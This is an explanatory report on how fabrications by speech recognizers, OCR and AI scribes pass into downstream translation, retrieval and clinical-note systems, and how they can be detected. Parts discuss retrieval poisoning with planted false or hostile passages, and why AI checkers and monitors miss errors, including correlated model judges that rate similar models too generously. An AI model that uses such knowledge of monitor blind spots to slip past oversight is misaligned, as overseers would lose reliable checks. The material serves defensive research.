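A direct model's mistakes may also be harder to notice. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compared the two designs on spoken commands in noise. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade chose the wrong action. The direct model often recovered the meaning in such cases, but in another command it changed "rap" to "rock". A later reader might question "Feet down" because it is a strange command for a heating system, but would have no reason to doubt a request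 for rock music.

Papi and colleagues had native speakers mark the errors that one system of each type made on clean speech. The annotators found 14 cases of overtranslation, where the translation is more specific than the original, in the cascade, 12 in the speech language model, and 7 in a direct system without a large language model. These numbers are small, but they suggest that adding a language model may encourage embellishment, whether the model works from a transcript or from the audio.

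### Going through a third language

Users may not know that a translation has gone through an intermediate language. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reasoning models that use one without being told to. Asked to translate Irish into Chinese, such a model might first write an English version in its reasoning and then translate that. The paper warns that this can distort meaning, especially in idioms, but does not measure how often. The reasoning model still has the Irish text and could check its English draft against it, unlike the second model in an ordinary pivot chain or a reader who receives only the Chinese.

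No published experiment seems to have measured how often a current language model repeats a fabrication planted in the intermediate text when it produces the final translation. In the repeated translations that Mohamed and colleagues studied, details changed over many rounds, but those results do not isolate this step. A second model asked only to translate faithfully would probably repeat nearly all such fabrications, since leaving one out would be a translation error.

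Translating directly, without an intermediate language, can be worse. Guerreiro and colleagues also tested direct translation between languages that rarely appear together in training data, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu. The medium-sized M2M model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations for these pairs. Going through English gives a model two chances to hallucinate, but the combined risk may still be lower if the model has seen far more examples of each step.

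## Retrieval pipelines: when several documents repeat the same invention

A translation model usually has only one text to work from, but the downstream model in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) often has several. A search program searches a collection of documents for passages that match a question, and a language model, called the reader, writes an answer from them. Organizations use RAG to answer questions about documents that were not in any model's training data, such as manuals, contracts or patient records.

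Upstream models often write part of the collection. A text-extraction program may get words wrong when it turns scanned pages into text. Some systems also store generated summaries of long documents, and a model may have written some of the documents, such as an AI scribe's notes.

A downstream model can check a passage against its own knowledge of the subject and against the other documents. Another document can reveal an error if its information was obtained independently of that error. If a note contains an invented metformin prescription, a pharmacy's dispensing record could expose it, but a referral letter based on the note could not.

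### Errors from scanned pages

In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much extraction errors affect the final answer. They collected 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages from textbooks, contracts, newspapers and other documents. Two small reader models averaged 36.1 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer when they used corrected text. With text from the best extraction program, they averaged 31.1, or 14% less. Part of this loss occurred because the search program found fewer of the right passages when their text contained errors. But even when the researchers gave the models the right page, the average was 43.9 with corrected text and 37.5 with extracted text.

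Using a larger model helped more with damaged formatting than with changed content. When the formatting was badly damaged, Qwen2-72B answered an extra 9.4% of questions correctly compared with the 7-billion-parameter version. When the extraction had changed the words or numbers themselves, the gain was only 3.5%. This makes sense, because a capable model can work out a mangled table if its contents are still there, but it can't restore a missing number.

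Zhang and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer without the documents, so the readers could seldom use their own knowledge to correct a page. They also did not count invented text separately from misread text. The best extraction program has a strong language model, which they think helps it with distorted pages. In speech recognition, a strong language model can also invent fluent text, so it would be worth measuring whether this happens with scans.

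*Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) compares searching extracted text with searching images of the pages. A reader model that gets the image can still look at the original page.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models would reject a false document when they already knew the right answer. They wrote 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and paired each with a document in which they had altered the answer. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so 31.3% of the time.

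The models were less likely to accept a document's value the further it was from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg (the reference answer was 30 mg). It changed its answer to 45 mg when an altered document gave that dose, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. The models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer, by between 1 and 4.5 points for every 10 points of extra probability they assigned to it, depending on the subject.

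A fluent document may be more persuasive than a crudely altered one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, researchers swapped one name in a passage for another, and models kept their own answers 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent accounts that supported the wrong answer throughout, and models followed them 96% of the time. An upstream model's inventions are probably more like the fluent accounts, since the model also writes the surrounding text.

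In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) show how much a model's own knowledge protects it from false claims. They asked models about dated news events and gave them a passage with a false answer. The instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge and told them to give whichever answer they believed. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of events before the end of its training data and 92.0% of later events. The questions in the two groups differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A patient's medication is like the later events, because the model has no prior knowledge of it to check the document against.

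Telling a model to check whether a passage is reliable can make its answers less accurate. Lai and Huang also told models to assess the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline to answer. For the older events, this instruction raised GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%. When the passage was true, its rate of right answers fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, nearly always because it declined to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini made both mistakes on a question about the caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in 2021. It accepted the invented "Freedom First Caucus" from a false passage but declined to answer when a true passage named the America First Caucus.

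The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority, not from the checking. On 902 recent questions, telling models to put the passage first without checking it increased their adoption of false answers, and adding the check reduced it in all five models tested. For the older events, warning models about misleading passages and telling them to put their own knowledge first restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the answers that the original checking instruction had displaced. This barely affected accuracy with true passages. Such a warning can help only where the model has relevant knowledge of its own.

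Current models hold on to familiar facts fairly well. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed one statement in a passage and counted how often a model replaced its own correct answer with the false one. The "soft" instruction let models overrule the documents, while the "strict" one told them to treat the documents as the primary source even if they seemed mistaken. These are the results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the text:

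| Reader | Soft instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Four models trained as search agents | 37.6% | 48.0% |

These rates are much lower than GPT-4o's in ClashEval, although the questions are different and probably easier. The strict figures partly measure instruction-following, since a model may have detected the error and still followed the document because it was told to. The search agents did worst, perhaps because their training led them to rely on what they find. But Zhou and colleagues had switched off live search, so the agents could not look for a second source.

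### When the false document comes from a model

A model may favor generated text even when a correct document is beside it. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) gave models two passages for each question, one from Wikipedia and one that a language model had written as background. It kept only questions on which the two passages led to different answers and exactly one was right. When the generated passage was right, GPT-4 correctly answered 91.3% of questions taken from real searches. When the Wikipedia passage was right, it correctly answered only 17.7%, although it had answered all of these correctly with that passage alone.

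Tan and colleagues found little evidence that the model preferred the generated passage because it had written the passage itself and the passage matched its own beliefs. The preference persisted when the generated passage contradicted what the model believed, and it extended to passages by other models, though it was usually stronger for the model's own. It seemed to matter more that generated passages resembled the question more closely and were complete, whereas the search program had cut the Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words.

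Both features could cause trouble in a collection that contains generated summaries. A summary is usually complete, and if its wording is also closer to the users' questions, the search program is more likely to find it. The reader model may then prefer the summary to the page it came from. These experiments used GPT-4 and older models, so current reader models may behave differently.

### What makes a second document count

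A second document corroborates a claim if it supports the claim independently of the first document and of any source they share. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a document is four times as likely to contain it if it is true than if it is false. One such document raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Five independent documents each multiply the odds by 4, giving 1,024:1, or 99.9%. If four of the five are copies of the first, the odds remain 4:1.

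In the ankle patient's case, the scribe's note, discharge summary, referral letter, medication list and billing record might all mention metformin or diabetes because of a single sentence that the speech recognizer invented. A reader asked whether the patient takes metformin would find what appear to be five independent sources that agree. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if someone had asked the patient again before writing one of them, but an automatic summarizer does not do that.

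*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "evidence root" for where a source's support ultimately comes from. It instructs a model to group sources by root and to require at least two roots. Two websites that republish one press release share a root, while two articles based on separate interviews do not. By this test, the five medical documents have one root, and the pharmacy's dispensing record would add a second.

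Repetition is common even within a single document. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long PDF files and found that for about one question in five, a required fact also appeared outside the passages marked as evidence. In a test with 15 already retrieved candidates, 52% of questions had at least one required fact that more than one candidate supported. These were ordinary facts, but an error that entered before the copying would spread in the same way.

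### Whether readers notice copies

Models seem to give copies at least as much weight as independent documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked four models disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and then gave them up to ten documents that opposed their answers. The documents came from different web pages in one condition and were paraphrases of a single page in the other.

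| Model | Changed answer, different pages | Changed answer, paraphrases of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade compares this with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard repeatedly. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the other pages were ordinary web text, so the preference for generated text that Tan and colleagues found could explain some of the difference. Naphade also left out the pages' URLs and dates, which might have helped the models recognize a shared origin. Even so, the models clearly gave the paraphrases more weight than they should have.

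Asking the reader model which document most influenced its decision helps little. Naphade had Llama name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right document on only 26% of questions.

Including a document that supports the opposing answer helps. When the models started with one document for each answer, they changed their answers less often. Llama also gave relatively more weight to independent pages than to paraphrases, though the smaller models did not always do so.

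*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) also found, in a much smaller experiment, that true passages limited the effect of false ones. The test used 74 questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly from memory. When given three Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o got about 28 of them wrong, apparently because the passages were often incomplete or only loosely relevant. Replacing one passage with a false one added about three errors, and replacing all three added about 14, which is still fewer than the number that occurred with ordinary retrieval.

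Additional documents can also reduce the influence of a false one without contradicting it. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, the rate at which GPT-4o followed the false answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. Claude Opus also followed the false answer slightly less often, but its rate of following a correct document fell too, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

Naphade suggests removing duplicates before the reader sees them. That would work for near-identical passages, but a diabetes billing code and a sentence about metformin look nothing alike, even if the code came from the sentence. Recognizing that they share an origin requires a record of how each document was produced.

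### Whether two checkers miss the same errors

Independence matters for checkers too. Suppose two models each miss 30% of fabrications and a system raises an alarm if either one objects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same fabrications, the second model adds nothing and the system still misses 30%. In general, for a miss rate m and a correlation r between the misses,

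share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, so half of the hoped-for improvement disappears.

The second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker independently flags 5% of sound passages, the pair flags 9.75% of them. If 1% of passages contain a fabrication, the pair catches 91% of fabrications instead of 70%, but the share of flags that are correct falls from about 12% to 9%.

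Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had each picked a wrong answer at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

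Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. It also differs from the quantity in the example above, which depends on how often both models are wrong in the first place. But the agreement matters when one model checks another's answer, because a checker that would have made the same mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason.

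In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are while adjusting for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divided by the largest value that difference could take. Their measure also used the probability each model gave to each answer.

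They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

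Choosing a checker from another company should therefore help somewhat, but perhaps less than expected. In Kim and colleagues' data, after adjusting for other factors, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, but by only 2.2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 6.6 on the other. Two models from different companies, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Both research groups found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, so two leading models from rival companies may still miss many of the same fabrications. A developer could test this by giving both models the same labeled fabrications and counting how many they both miss.

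No choice of checkers can supply evidence that is missing from the text. A panel of text-only checkers is a text-only detector, so the total variation bound applies to the whole panel. In the example, recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by 65 percentage points for one checker and by about 81 for an independent pair. If the total variation distance is only 0.65, the pair can't reach 81, so the checkers' errors can't be independent.

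### CHARM and the evidence it consults

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) proposes CHARM, a system that monitors a chain for errors while it runs. The chain is a GPT-4o agent that forms a query, retrieves documents, reasons about them, uses tools and writes an answer. Mishra designed CHARM to catch errors that pass a check on any single stage, like the note that was faithful to a false transcript.

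CHARM combines scores from three detectors. One estimates whether the retrieved evidence supports each stage's output, one measures how far the meaning drifts between stages, and one looks for unexplained rises in GPT-4o's confidence. The system raises an alarm if

0.4 × evidence score + 0.4 × drift score + 0.2 × confidence score ≥ 0.55

Each score lies between 0 and 1, so no detector can trigger an alert alone. A false claim that conflicts with the evidence but causes neither drift nor a rise in confidence would not be flagged.

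Mishra planted 1,500 errors by replacing the top document with a false version, adding a misleading hint, inserting hostile passages into the collection, or deleting hedges such as "possibly". CHARM caught 89.4% of the errors within one stage of their introduction, with a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. (The paper mentions 500 clean runs, but its four sets add up to 600.) RAGAS, which compares answers with retrieved documents, caught 41.7%. When GPT-4o reviewed its own final answers, it flagged 12.8% of the errors and 14.5% of the clean runs, which is worse than random.

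CHARM's detectors can use the retrieved evidence, including a summary of the top three documents, and GPT-4o's word probabilities, as well as the text that one stage passes to the next. Mishra replaced the top document but left the other two unaltered, so the summary would normally still include correct evidence. If all three had repeated the same invention, the summary would have contained it too, and an answer based on it would have matched the evidence at every stage.

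Mishra did not report a test in which several documents repeated the same invention. The closest test used a harder set in which each run included the correct document and three false ones. Detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%, but Mishra does not state whether the false documents agreed with one another.

Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 cases in which the agent reached a wrong answer without any planted error. CHARM raised an alarm in 38 of them, and the other 12 went wrong only in the final step. This is encouraging, but the pilot included no correct runs, so it can't show how often CHARM would raise false alarms.

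After an alarm, CHARM can search again, return to an earlier stage or call a separate verifier. The verifier had the highest success rate, resolving 95.2% of the errors it handled. It uses GPT-4o mini, receives only the question and the disputed claim, and searches its own fixed copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini comes from the same company as the model it checks, so most of the verifier's independence probably comes from the separate evidence, although Mishra did not test the effects of the model and the evidence separately. The agent's own documents also came from Wikipedia, so the verifier had a clean copy of the source. For the ankle patient, the equivalent would be the recording, or a pharmacy record that was not compiled from the notes.

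## What an upstream model can pass along to make checking possible

A hospital can give later models some evidence from the recording without sending them the recording. For example, a speech recognizer could attach a confidence score to each word or mark the stretches where it detected no speech. This side information depends on the audio, so the limit on text-only detection no longer applies. Detection is now limited by the total variation distance between faithful and fabricated pairs of text and side information, which is never smaller than the distance for the text alone.

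Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speech detector finds silence behind 70% of fabricated passages and 1% of faithful ones. If 1% of all passages are fabricated, a passage where the detector finds silence has about a 41% chance of being fabricated. In the earlier example, a passage that was only out of place had about an 11% chance. If the two clues are independent, a passage with both has about an 89% chance.

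### Confidence scores

A speech recognizer's confidence in a word is usually the probability its decoder gave to that word. Passing it on takes almost no extra computation, because the recognizer already calculates it. But the decoder relies on language patterns as well as sound, so it can give a high score to a common phrase it transcribed from silence and a low score to a rare drug name that was spoken clearly.

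Whisper's built-in filter has this weakness. It discards a segment only if the estimated probability of no speech is above 60% and the average log probability of the text is below −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for each piece of text. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 26,963 clips of mostly non-speech sounds. The filter let through 72.6% of them for Whisper small and 86.9% for Whisper large-v3. Some clips contained voices, but the filter still let through 73.6% of a set chosen to exclude them when used with large-v3. Aparin and colleagues counted a hallucination whenever a clip got through the filter, without checking what Whisper wrote, so these figures measure how often the filter fails, not how often Whisper invents text.

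A downstream language model could do better by using the scores together with the words. *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (Meripo and Konam, 2022) tested this on 3,807 recorded conversations between doctors and patients, transcribed by Google's speech service. The detector combined Google's confidence scores with BERT's encoding of the transcript to judge whether each short segment contained a wrong medical term. It caught 80.5% of the faulty segments, and 72.1% of its flags were correct. Its overall error rate implies that about 54% of the test segments were faulty and that it wrongly flagged about 36% of the rest.

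Meripo and Konam did not test BERT without the scores, so we can't tell from their result how much the scores helped. The errors were also of every kind, not only fabrications. In one, a mishearing, the recognizer transcribed Symbicort, an asthma inhaler, as "civil court".

That detector was trained on tens of thousands of labeled segments to interpret Google's scores. A general-purpose model given "0.62" beside a word may lack the information to determine whether that score is low for the recognizer that produced it. A warning in plain words might work better. The models in Kwon's experiment became much more cautious when a claim included "probably", and GPT-4o nearly stopped presenting weakly sourced claims as established when Jiao and colleagues attached an explicit label. Those experiments concerned access rights and web pages, so they are only indirect evidence about transcripts.

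### Alternative transcripts and second recognizers

A recognizer can also pass on several versions of the same passage, either lower-ranked transcripts from a single run or the results of repeated runs. Invented text should vary more between versions than text transcribed from real speech. Koenecke and colleagues used this difference to find fabrications by transcribing each recording twice. Running the recognizer again at least doubles the computation. Comparing versions also misses any invention that comes out the same each time, and it produces false alarms because mumbled speech can lead to different transcripts too.

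A second recognizer from another developer should invent fewer of the same phrases as the first. It probably would not have written the same twelve words about blood in the stool and metformin. But all seven recognizers in HALAS invented "thank you" and "okay", so when two recognizers agree on phrases like these, that is weak evidence that anyone said them.

Two recognizers may also share components. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, uses a large language model as its decoder, but its encoder is an unmodified copy of Whisper large-v3's. Any information this encoder drops or distorts is lost to both systems.

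A downstream model with an independent second transcript still can't always tell which transcript is right. If only one transcript mentions metformin, either that recognizer invented the sentence or the other one missed it. Keeping only what both transcripts contain would remove many inventions, but it would also delete real speech that either recognizer missed. For a safety-critical statement, flagging the disagreement and having someone listen to the audio would be better.

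### Timings and silence

Word timings can show that a recognizer wrote too many words for the time available, or that it wrote words where nobody was speaking. The first was the strongest cue for Jasiński and colleagues' classifier when it did not have the correct transcript. Timings take up little space and add almost no private information to the transcript.

The recognizer's own timings are not enough, however, because it also has to assign a time to any word it invents, and that time may fall next to real speech. A separate speech detector provides a more independent check. It can also remove silence and noise before transcription. In Barański and colleagues' experiment, this reduced errors more than cleaning up the text did.

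A speech detector is much less useful when the noise is also speech. If a radio or another patient was audible in the ankle consultation, the detector would have found speech where the recognizer wrote "I take Metformin". It would also miss an invented sentence that replaced a mumbled one of about the same length.

### Scores from inside the recognizer

Jasiński and colleagues detected hallucinations from Whisper's internal states almost as well as from a comparison with the correct transcript. A speech recognizer could run a similar detector while transcribing and attach a score to each passage. Other researchers have had mixed results with detectors that read different parts of a recognizer.

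*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to tell error-free transcripts from those with the highest word error rates. The probes read the state of Whisper large-v3's decoder at the end of each transcript. The best probe was right 93.4% of the time on audiobook recordings and 88.1% on sentences read by volunteers. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6%.

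Glazer and colleagues call the bad transcripts hallucinations, but they selected them only by word error rate. Whisper gets about 2% of words wrong on these audiobooks, so many of the 200 worst transcripts probably contained ordinary mishearings. The test was also easy for the probes because it left out transcripts between the two extremes.

In another test, the probes had to distinguish 400 clips of speech from 400 of other sounds, chosen mainly from those that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. Probes on the decoder's middle layers got every clip right. Whisper seems to contain much better evidence that no one is speaking than its filter uses. But the speech and the other sounds came from different collections, and the decoder's state also reflects the words it has just written, so the probes may have partly learned to recognize the sound of a particular collection or stock phrases.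 Finding an invented sentence in the middle of a real conversation would be harder.

Whisper's encoder processes the audio before the decoder writes any text. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers on the encoder's values to predict which clips of non-speech sounds would get past Whisper's filter. For large-v3, the AUC on new recordings was 0.77, averaged over the encoder's layers. It rose to 0.80 when a sparse autoencoder first converted the values into a much longer list in which only 50 entries are active at a time. Each entry is then more likely to represent a single feature of the sound. Since the clips were mostly non-speech, this test can't show whether the classifiers would distinguish invented words from spoken ones.

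Aparin and colleagues then adjusted the most informative entries to make Whisper treat more of the clips as silent. The share of clips that passed large-v3's filter fell from 86.9% to 27.3%. The word error rate on clean English audiobooks rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, but the character error rate on two sets of Chinese speech rose from about 10% to at least 60%. They suspect the Chinese errors rose so much partly because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. Passing along a warning score seems safer than changing the recognizer, because a wrong score does not alter the transcript.

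*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) studies two speech recognizers that use large language models, Voxtral-3B and Qwen2-Audio. As a recognizer writes each word, its attention weights show how strongly it draws on each part of the audio and on the words already written. In a good transcript, some of this attention moves steadily forward through the recording. In a hallucinated one, it may return to the beginning and stay there.

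The researchers trained detectors on these patterns, using 40,000 clips of European Parliament speeches. The table compares a detector that measured how much attention went to the audio with one that measured only the recognizer's average uncertainty about its words. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

| Recognizer and recordings | Word uncertainty | Attention to the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral, parliamentary speeches | 34%, 55% | 61%, 68% |
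| Voxtral, telephone calls | 55%, 55% | 74%, 40% |
| Qwen2-Audio, parliamentary speeches | 50%, 50% | 58%, 54% |
| Qwen2-Audio, telephone calls | 83%, 45% | 95%, 29% |

Attention helped most with Voxtral on parliamentary speeches, where the detector wrongly flagged only about 1% of clips whose transcripts had no fabrications. If 1% of transcripts contained fabrications, about 38% of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with about 5% for Gemini reading short transcripts without the audio. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different recordings and definitions.

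On telephone calls, the attention detector for Qwen2-Audio flagged 67% of all clips, although only about 21% counted as hallucinated. It still ranked the clips fairly well, so a threshold set for telephone calls might have fixed much of the problem. A clinic would need its own labeled recordings to set one. The detectors did not transfer to translation. Those trained on transcription flagged at least 84% of translations, and new detectors trained on translation caught less than a third of the bad translations.

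The labels also skew toward severe cases. Waldendorf and colleagues labeled most clips automatically, using a rule that combined word error rate with a measure of changed meaning. When they checked the rule against human judgments, 98% of the clips it labeled as hallucinations were real ones, but it found only 44% of the hallucinations that humans had found. The rule would often have missed a short fabrication in an otherwise accurate transcript.

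All these detectors need access to the recognizer's internal values. Meripo and Konam point out that commercial speech services are often black boxes to their customers, so a hospital would usually depend on the vendor to compute the scores.

### Links from a claim to its evidence

A note writer can link each claim to the part of the transcript that supports it. If the note lists an aspirin allergy and the linked passage is only about headaches, a later model can detect the mistake. Requiring exact quotations can remove many unsupported entries even when the transcript is bad, as Jiang and colleagues showed with their evidence filter.

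However, the quotation "I take Metformin" would pass a check against the transcript, because the transcript already contains the recognizer's fabrications. The match may even make the claim look more trustworthy than it is.

A link to the transcript can still help indirectly, because the transcript contains clues that the note leaves out. Someone who follows the link from "metformin" would see the unanswered question about blood in the stool and might become suspicious. The link would have to include the surrounding conversation, though, because the three quoted words look normal on their own.

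The link has to lead to the audio if someone is to check the recognizer. A time range beside "metformin" would let a clinician or an audio-capable model replay a few seconds instead of the whole consultation. The time range might be slightly wrong if it comes from the recognizer, so the clip should include a little extra audio on either side. The link stops working once somebody deletes the recording.

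### Comparing the transcript with the audio

Meripo and Konam's main detector compared the transcript directly with the audio. One model converted the sound into a list of numbers, BERT did the same for the text, and a classifier predicted whether the two matched. The detector needed no information from inside the recognizer, so it could check transcripts from any vendor.

Giving the detector access to the audio raised recall for wrong medical terms to 88.2%, from 80.5% for the version that used confidence scores. Both versions wrongly flagged about 36% of correct segments. Across all error types, F1 rose only from 70.4% to 73.3%. These gains are modest, but the models were small by current standards. The detector also averaged the audio over segments of up to 30 seconds, which may have hidden a single wrong word.

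Newer models can process a recording and its transcript together. When Kudryavtsev and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the audio, it introduced errors into far fewer correct transcripts than it did without the audio. The experiment tested correcting transcripts rather than detecting fabrications, but it shows that a current model can use a recording to avoid bad guesses.

A model with a strong language component may still choose a likely word over the one actually spoken. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings in which a speaker says an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit. Whisper transcribed the more likely word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. A checker with the same tendency could approve a plausible mistake even when given the recording that disproves it. This is probably a bigger problem for similar-sounding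 words than for a whole sentence invented over silence.

### Checking against earlier records

Another option is to check a claim against a record made before the consultation. *VeriFact* (Chung et al., 2025) describes a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays. It splits each summary into simple statements, and a language model judges whether the patient's record supports each one. The system agreed with the clinicians' final, adjudicated judgments up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The test data, PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), come from the same collection of intensive care records that Liu and colleagues used.

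The agreement rate does not measure how many fabrications the system would catch. If the record supported 90% of the statements, for example, a checker that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time while catching no fabrications. Recall and the false-alarm rate for unsupported statements would be more informative.

This kind of check can expose the summarizer's own fabrications but not those already in the patient's notes. For a new consultation, records independent of the scribe could confirm or cast doubt on a long-term prescription, a past operation or an earlier test result.

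But the main purpose of a consultation is often to learn something new. Earlier records can't confirm the symptom that brought the patient in, when it started, or what the doctor found on examination today. Nor can they confirm a newly discovered allergy, a medicine bought without a prescription, or advice the doctor has just given. A checker would have to report these claims as unsupported whether they were true or invented.

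A missing earlier record is therefore a reason to question a claim, but not to delete it. If the dispensing history contains no metformin, the note may be wrong, or the patient may have got the drug from another pharmacy. A system that deleted every unsupported claim would also delete the new information the note was written to record.

### How long the recording survives

The recording would settle many of these questions, but scribe companies and hospitals often delete it soon after the clinician approves the note. NHS England's information governance guidance for AI scribes, *Guidance for IG professionals* (last updated in June 2026), allows organizations to delete both the recording and the transcript after sign-off, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests that clinicians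 tell patients about this deletion at the start of the appointment.

Retention periods vary widely between providers. The scribe described in Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* never keeps the audio, while EverHealth deletes it when the clinician finalizes the note. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. According to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCLA Health keeps files for 14 days and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a six-year period for audio, transcripts and finished notes. Under Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*, each medical practice chooses its own period, and the company deletes nothing if the practice doesn't choose one.

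There are good reasons to delete recordings. A recording contains everything people said, including remarks about relatives and personal details that a clinician would leave out of the note. NHS England's guidance warns against storing the same information in several places or for longer than necessary. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that patients and practitioners worry about recordings of mental health appointments.

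*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch, England's official patient watchdog, includes a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults. In the poll, 48% said they would be comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine health check, compared with 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. A patient who distrusts the recording may leave out something important. Keeping recordings longer could therefore make fabrications easier to check but some notes less complete.

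Hospitals have options between deleting everything at sign-off and keeping it for years. They could compute confidence scores, silence markers and internal-state scores before deleting the audio, since these reveal much less about the patient than the recording does. They could also keep short clips that support safety-critical entries, or a sample of recordings for audits, which NHS England's exception for monitoring seems to allow. Keeping the transcript without the audio would help identify fabrications by the note-writing model, but usually not those by the speech recognizer.

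Patients may be unable to use the recording even while it exists. Majid Afshar, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the Oman Observer that patients typically can't access the audio or transcript. Under the NHS England guidance, patients can request copies, and an organization should pause deletion when it receives a request. But a patient who first sees an error weeks after sign-off may ask after the recording has been deleted.

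Even a complete recording only establishes what people said. If a clinician mistakenly tells a patient that they have diabetes, the recording will support a false diagnosis.

### What clinicians and patients notice

If the recording is gone, the best remaining evidence may be the memories of the people who were there. NHS England makes clinicians responsible for the accuracy of the note and tells them to check it every time they use a scribe. They can catch inventions that a text-only model could not. In BJGP Life's *The double edged sword*, a general practitioner describes how a scribe falsely recorded the doctor telling a patient to "continue their Prozac". Many patients take Prozac, so the note was plausible, but the doctor knew the advice was invented.

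The same doctor found that reviewing and editing a note often took almost as long as writing one. This tempts clinicians to read quickly, since saving time is one of the main reasons to use a scribe. Their memory may also become less reliable. University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review in which some clinicians said they did not recognize their own notes.

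*Evaluating hospital course summarization*, a study led by William Small of NYU Langone Health, tested how well doctors improve drafts under time pressure. Ten resident doctors edited hospital summaries written by physicians or by a language model, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes to review each patient's record. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that the residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries, but that senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in those drafts.

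The hospital is concerned that clinicians may trust polished AI text too much. The residents did not know which drafts came from AI, so AI's reputation can't explain why they edited those drafts less. The fluent style might explain it, or the AI drafts may have needed less work on wording or organization. The findings do not show what share of fabrications the residents caught. The residents also had to rely on the record, whereas a doctor reviewing a note of their own consultation can draw on memory.

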